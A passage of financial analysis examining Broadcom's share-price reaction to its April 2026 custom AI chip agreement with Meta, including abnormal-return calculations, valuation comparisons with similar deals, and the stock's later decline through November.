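| Meta | $662.49 | $671.58 | +1.4% |
| Nvidia | $196.51 | $198.87 | +1.2% |
| AMD | $255.07 | $258.12 | +1.2% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Index | 1,683.62 | 1,684.12 | +0.03% |

The AMD prices are from Stoculator's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. (AMD) NASDAQ* (2026), and the index values are from FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Index (NASDAQESOX)* (2026). Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gives a slightly higher price for Meta, $673.10, perhaps because it was compiled half an hour after the close.

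Nvidia's shares rose on the day and did slightly better than the S&P 500. They would probably have lagged the market if investors had thought the Meta deal would greatly reduce Nvidia's sales.

### How much of the rise was abnormal

An abnormal return is the part of a share's move that general market movements do not explain. The simplest version of the calculation is:

Abnormal return = R − β × M

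- R is the change in Broadcom's share price.
- M is the change in a benchmark, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies.
- β (beta) is the share's sensitivity, meaning how many percent it usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%.

The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on 15 April. Chip shares usually swing more than the market, so a beta of 1.5 is a reasonable assumption. At that beta, the market accounts for 1.2 points of Broadcom's 4.2% gain, leaving an abnormal return of 3.0%. The result depends on the benchmark and the beta.

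| Benchmark | Change on 15 April | Beta | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.8% | 1.0 | 3.4% |
| S&P 500 | +0.8% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| S&P 500 | +0.8% | 2.0 | 2.6% |
| Very large growth companies (a Vanguard fund) | +1.9% | 1.0 | 2.3% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +0.2% | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| Nvidia | +1.2% | 0.75 | 3.3% |

The beta of 0.75 in the last row is estimated from Broadcom's and Nvidia's closing prices on the 58 trading days before 15 April. Nvidia is an imperfect benchmark because the Meta news could have affected its shares too, but daily prices for both companies make it possible to check how unusual Broadcom's move was.

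Broadcom's abnormal return of 3.3% was on the edge of statistical significance. On those 58 days, the prediction from Nvidia's shares typically missed Broadcom's actual move by about 1.9 percentage points, so the return was 1.7 times the typical miss. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they rule out chance. The 58 days include 5 March, just after Broadcom's quarterly results, and 7 April, just after its agreement with Google. Without those two days, the typical miss falls to about 1.6 points and the ratio rises to about two.

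Raw price changes give a similar impression. Broadcom's shares rose by more than 4.2% on seven of the 58 days, or about one day in eight, and never fell by that much. Four of the seven gains came between 31 March and 10 April.

### What one day can establish

Broadcom's shares rose only 0.3% in the regular session on 14 April, then jumped by more than 3% within hours of the announcement. The timing of the jump, more than its size, suggests that the announcement caused it, and it is hard to think of another cause.

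The evening price came soon after the news, so little else could have influenced it, but few people were trading. The next day's close reflects the views of many more investors, who had had time to read the details but were also reacting to other news. According to Briefing.com, the S&P 500 reached a record high on 15 April amid hopes of further talks between the United States and Iran, while the chip equipment maker ASML fell 2.4% after it lowered its forecast for the next quarter. Microsoft's shares rose 4.6% that day and Tesla's rose 7.6%, both more than Broadcom's.

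Both measures still show a gain of roughly 3% after allowing for the market, so it is fairly safe to say that the announcement raised Broadcom's share price.

The rise in Broadcom's shares does not show which part of the news investors liked, because the companies announced the first gigawatt, the plans through 2029, the networking work and Tan's departure from Meta's board together. Share prices also react only to new information, so if some investors had expected an extension, part of the deal's value was already in the $380.78 share price. The rise reflects what investors believed on one day in April, before anyone had tested the chips that Broadcom will deliver.

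### What the gain was worth in dollars

Broadcom was worth about $1.8 trillion before the announcement, so a gain of 3.5% added $63 billion. The full first-day gain of 4.2% added $75 billion, of which about $54 billion was abnormal if beta is 1.5. These estimates use a count of about 4.72 billion shares, which is implied by the $421.31 share price and $1.99 trillion market value that Bloomberg Linea's *Quote AVGO* (2026) gives for 1 May. MarketBeat's *Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026) implies a similar count, 4.75 billion, at the end of June.

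These sums are several times the profit that Broadcom can expect from the first gigawatt. Estimates of its revenue per gigawatt run from about $12 billion to $25 billion, and Tan's own range goes slightly higher. By Wheatley's figures, Broadcom's net income in the quarter that ended in August was $13.1 billion, or 44% of its $29.6 billion revenue. Custom chips have lower margins than Broadcom's software, so the table is based on an after-tax profit of 40% of the revenue from Meta, which may still be too high.

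| Revenue per GW | Profit from 1 GW | Profit from 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $4.8 billion | $14.4 billion |
| $25 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |

Even if Broadcom sold Meta three gigawatts at $25 billion each, its profit would be less than half of $63 billion, and some of that profit would not arrive until the end of 2028. To earn the full $63 billion, Broadcom would have to sell Meta about six gigawatts at that price, or about 13 at $12 billion each.

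Investors, though, value a company on the profit they expect it to earn, not just on its signed orders. If they expected the Meta work to add $3 billion of profit a year, and paid 20 times annual profit for a growing business, the work would be worth $60 billion. To earn that profit, Broadcom would need to sell Meta between a third and two-thirds of a gigawatt a year, which is less than the pace Tan later described. The gain is therefore reasonable if Meta keeps buying well after 2029, but too large if it stops after three gigawatts.

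Investors must also have priced in part of the profit already. Raghunath (2026), in *Broadcom Stock Pops 3% As Meta Platforms Agrees To Massive Custom AI Chip Deal*, notes that Tan told investors in March to expect over $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027 from six customers, including Meta. If investors had already counted on half of the Meta work, the April news would have to imply twice as much total business to justify the same gain.

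### New revenue, relief or optimism

New revenue is the most obvious explanation for the rise, and it fits the timing. Investors might also have been relieved that MTIA had survived the doubts of early 2026, or eager to buy any stock connected with custom chips.

If relief was the main cause, the earlier doubts should have hurt Broadcom's shares, but there is little sign that they did. In the last week of February, AMD announced its six-gigawatt order from Meta and The Information reported Meta's design problems. Broadcom's shares fell 3.9% that week and Nvidia's fell 6.7%, so Broadcom's did slightly better than their usual relationship with Nvidia's would predict.

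Share moves on a few days suggest otherwise. On 24 February, the day of the AMD announcement, Broadcom's shares fell 1.5% while Nvidia's rose 0.7%. On 5 March, the day after Tan called the MTIA roadmap "alive and well", Broadcom's rose 4.8% while Nvidia's barely moved. But Tan said this on the call where Broadcom reported strong quarterly results, which probably mattered more. Any relief his words brought also came six weeks before the Meta announcement. Investors may have felt more relief when Meta itself confirmed the partnership, since a customer's commitment is worth more than a supplier's assurance, but by then little of the loss was left to reverse.

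Investors were strongly optimistic about AI chips in general. An exchange-traded fund that holds US-listed chip shares gained 27.7% in the first 21 days of April, more than in any full month since its launch in 2001, according to Benzinga's *Something Historic Is Happening In Chip ETFs* (2026). Between the end of March and 14 April, Broadcom's shares rose 23%, while those of AMD, which mainly sells general-purpose chips, rose 25%. Investors therefore do not seem to have singled out custom chips.

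This optimism explains the two weeks before the announcement much better than the day after it. On 15 April the equal-weighted chip index was flat. Broadcom's gain added about 0.14 points to the index, which has about 30 companies, so the others fell slightly on average. Investors may still have reacted more strongly to good news about Broadcom than they would have in a gloomier month.

New revenue therefore remains the best explanation for the rise, as long as that includes revenue from a longer and larger business with Meta and not just from the first gigawatt. Relief probably played a small part.

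### Why Meta's shares barely moved

Meta's shares were little changed in extended trading, according to Babu, or up 0.5%, according to Malik. Investors may still have seen value in the hedge, since even a valuable one would barely move the share price of a company this large.

Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion, based on roughly 2.5 billion shares. If its own chips match GPUs, one gigawatt of them would save about $10 billion, or 0.6% of Meta's value, before tax and any allowance for failure or delay. The savings would start only once the chips are in use, in 2027 or later. A half-percent rise in Meta's shares would fairly reflect those savings, but the shares can move several times as much without any news about chips. They had risen 4.4% in the regular session on 14 April, before the announcement.

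The deal's value as insurance against higher Nvidia prices is even smaller. With two gigawatts of its own chips on order, Meta would avoid $14 billion of extra cost if Nvidia raised its prices by 20%. If the chance of such an increase is one in ten, the protection is worth $1.4 billion on average, less than 0.1% of Meta's value.

Meta had also unveiled its chip roadmap in March, so investors already knew it intended to keep building its own chips. The new commitment meant more spending, which some investors may have disliked, so a flat share price could reflect a small gain offset by a small loss.

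The two companies' share price reactions are hard to compare. Both companies were worth about the same, so a deal worth $10 billion to each would have raised both shares by about 0.6%. Broadcom's rise of more than 3% suggests that investors thought the deal was worth far more to the supplier than the visible savings were worth to the customer. That is plausible, because the whole price Meta pays is revenue for Broadcom, while Meta's benefit is only the difference between that price and the cost of the alternative.

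### Reactions to similar announcements

Broadcom's shares reacted more strongly to its agreements with OpenAI and Google, and AMD's reacted more strongly to its own deal with Meta.

| Announcement | Shares | First-day rise | Market value added | Computing named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Broadcom | Nearly 10% | About $150 billion | 10 GW |
| Meta and AMD, February 2026 | AMD | 8.8% | About $28 billion | Up to 6 GW |
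| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | Broadcom | 6.2% | About $92 billion | 3.5 GW for Anthropic, no figure for Google |
| Meta, April 2026 | Broadcom | 4.2% | About $75 billion | More than 1 GW |

The OpenAI figure overstates the effect of the news. On 13 October 2025 the S&P 500 rose about 1.6%, recovering part of a steep fall the previous Friday. With a beta of 1.5, Broadcom had an abnormal return of about 7.5%. The Google reaction needs almost no adjustment, because Nvidia's shares rose just 0.3% on 7 April, so nearly all of Broadcom's 6.2% gain was specific to the company.

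Broadcom gained about $15 billion in market value per gigawatt from the OpenAI announcement and $75 billion per gigawatt from Meta's, so investors evidently did not treat a gigawatt as a fixed amount of profit. They may have seen Meta's first gigawatt as the start of a much larger program, whereas OpenAI's ten gigawatts were meant to be the whole program. Meta can also pay for its chips from an established business, while OpenAI could not, and Broadcom has since had to arrange outside financing for OpenAI's chips.

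AMD gained less than $5 billion in market value per gigawatt, the least of the four. It had offered Meta about a tenth of the company in shares, so existing shareholders had to give up part of the benefit. AMD's percentage gain was still twice Broadcom's because AMD was much smaller, worth around $320 billion at the time, so comparing percentages alone would make its deal look like the bigger event.

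The order of the announcements may also have mattered. The Meta agreement was Broadcom's second large deal in eight days, so investors who had just raised their expectations because of the Google deal had less reason to be surprised. Malik notes that the shares had gained about 30% since 30 March, most of it before the Meta news.

### Why the shares fell after June

Broadcom's shares went on rising for seven weeks after the announcement and then lost all of the gain.

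| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with $380.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | $421.31 | +11% |
| 3 June, before the quarterly results | $479.23 | +26% |
| 4 June, during trading | $418.91 | +10% |
| 29 June | $372.45 | −2% |
| 4 September, after the next results | $357.89 | −6% |
| 23 October | $321.68 | −16% |
| 20 November, during trading | $306.97 | −19% |
| 30 November | $327.08 | −14% |

The results of 3 June started the decline, although they were very good by ordinary standards. Revenue rose 48% from a year earlier to $22.2 billion, and AI revenue rose 143% to $10.8 billion. The next day the shares fell by more than 14% at one point. Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026) attributes the fall to "lofty expectations" for the custom chip business, while Tech Times' *Broadcom Pivots to Chips Only as AI Guidance Miss Drags Down the Semiconductor Sector* (2026) blames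 Broadcom's AI forecast in particular. *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 12.6%* (Griffin, 2026) reports that investors had traded 80 million shares by early afternoon, about three times the daily average.

On the June call, Tan also forecast three gigawatts for Meta, about three times the firm commitment in the April agreement. Broadcom's shares still lost some $300 billion in value, four times what they had gained on the Meta news. Investors clearly cared far more about the forecast for all of Broadcom's customers together than about Meta.

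The September results beat expectations on most counts.

| | Result or forecast | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $29.59 billion | $29.36 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.32 | $3.24 |
| AI revenue | $16.7 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Infrastructure software revenue | $8.75 billion | $8.82 billion |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $34.8 billion | $35.03 billion |

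The figures are from Wheatley, who mislabels Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue as revenue for the whole semiconductor business. The forecast was less than 1% below what analysts wanted, yet the shares slipped almost 2% in late trading. That left them up 6% for the year, half the S&P 500's gain. They recovered a little the following week, rising 3% on 8 September from a previous close of $357.89 (Wallace, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Up 3%*).

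In October the worry shifted from Broadcom's forecasts to its customers' ability to pay. Tan said at an event in Singapore that a shortage of capital could be the AI industry's next constraint, after chips and memory. *Broadcom Falls 4% as CEO Hock Tan's Capital Warning Hangs Over AI Chips* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the shares were down 4% on 16 October, while a fund of chip companies was down 2.7%. This suggests that more than half of Broadcom's loss that day came from a general decline in chip shares. Moadel also notes that Broadcom sells custom chips to a few buyers, so a spending cut by one customer can hurt it more than it would hurt Nvidia.

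Griffin's *Why Is Broadcom Inc. (NASDAQ: AVGO) Stock Down 7% This Year?* (2026) also attributes much of the decline to concentration. Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 55% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in August. The semiconductor business had grown from 57% to 70% of revenue in a year, and it has a lower gross margin than the software business. Broadcom can therefore increase its total profit while earning less on each dollar of sales. Griffin cautions that no public source can explain every trade. The same limit applies to journalists' same-day explanations.

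Broadcom's shares fell further in mid-November. International Business Times' *Broadcom Drops for Second Day as Rothschild Downgrade, Nvidia Turmoil Deepen AI Chip Selloff* (2026) cites as reasons a downgrade by the brokerage Rothschild, upheaval in Nvidia's leadership, and doubts about whether companies can keep spending so much on AI data centers. On 20 November, a report emerged that Google had cut its 2027 orders for a Broadcom-designed TPU by about a fifth. Seyfferth (2026), in *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen*, puts that day's fall at 11%.

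Google's orders cannot have been the only cause of Broadcom's fall. The S&P 500 fell 2.1% the same day, which accounts for about three percentage points of Broadcom's loss at a beta of 1.5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom (AVGO) Drops 10.5% Intraday, Dragging Key Partners Lower* (2026) shows three related companies, Astera Labs, Arista Networks and Dell, down 9–10% around midday. Some of them might sell less if Google bought fewer TPUs, but Dell mainly sells servers with other companies' chips. Investors seem to have been selling shares in AI hardware companies in general.

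Broadcom's 11% fall on 20 November erased roughly $180 billion of market value, while the missing million chips might cost it $9 billion or somewhat more in revenue. As with the Meta deal in April, the change in market value was many times the profit directly at stake. News about one customer, good or bad, seems to change what investors believe about Broadcom's whole custom chip business.

None of the reported causes of the fall since June concerns Meta. News about the Meta partnership was mostly good during these months, with a first order, a larger total and a schedule that Tan called "on track". The fall is therefore not evidence that the April deal went badly, and the shares might have fallen further without it.

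The price investors would pay for each dollar of expected sales fell. In April, Broadcom's market value was about $18 for each dollar of the $100 billion in AI revenue that Tan had forecast for 2027. By the end of November, Broadcom's forecast for fiscal 2027 had risen to about $115 billion, but its market value was less than $14 per dollar of that forecast. The comparison is rough because Broadcom also has a software business, but it shows how the shares could fall while the business grew.

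### Before the December results

*Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that Broadcom's shares had closed at $327.08. That was 14% below their price just before the Meta announcement and 18% below their close on 15 April.

Analysts were more optimistic than the price suggests. Goldman Sachs had cut its 12-month price target from $540 to $460 and UBS from $470 to $425, but both still recommended buying the shares. 4investors' *Broadcom Aktie* (2026) reports targets of $575 and $580 from two other firms. JPMorgan expects $125 billion of AI revenue in the new fiscal year, about $10 billion more than Broadcom itself has forecast. The four price targets range from 30% to 77% above the share price, so they are not much help in deciding what the company is worth.

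Broadcom is due to report its fourth-quarter results after the market closes on 9 December. It has forecast revenue of $34.8 billion, including $21.7 billion from AI chips. Tan also said an MTIA accelerator would begin production shipments that quarter. Confirmation of those shipments would be better evidence about the Meta partnership than another day's move in the share price.
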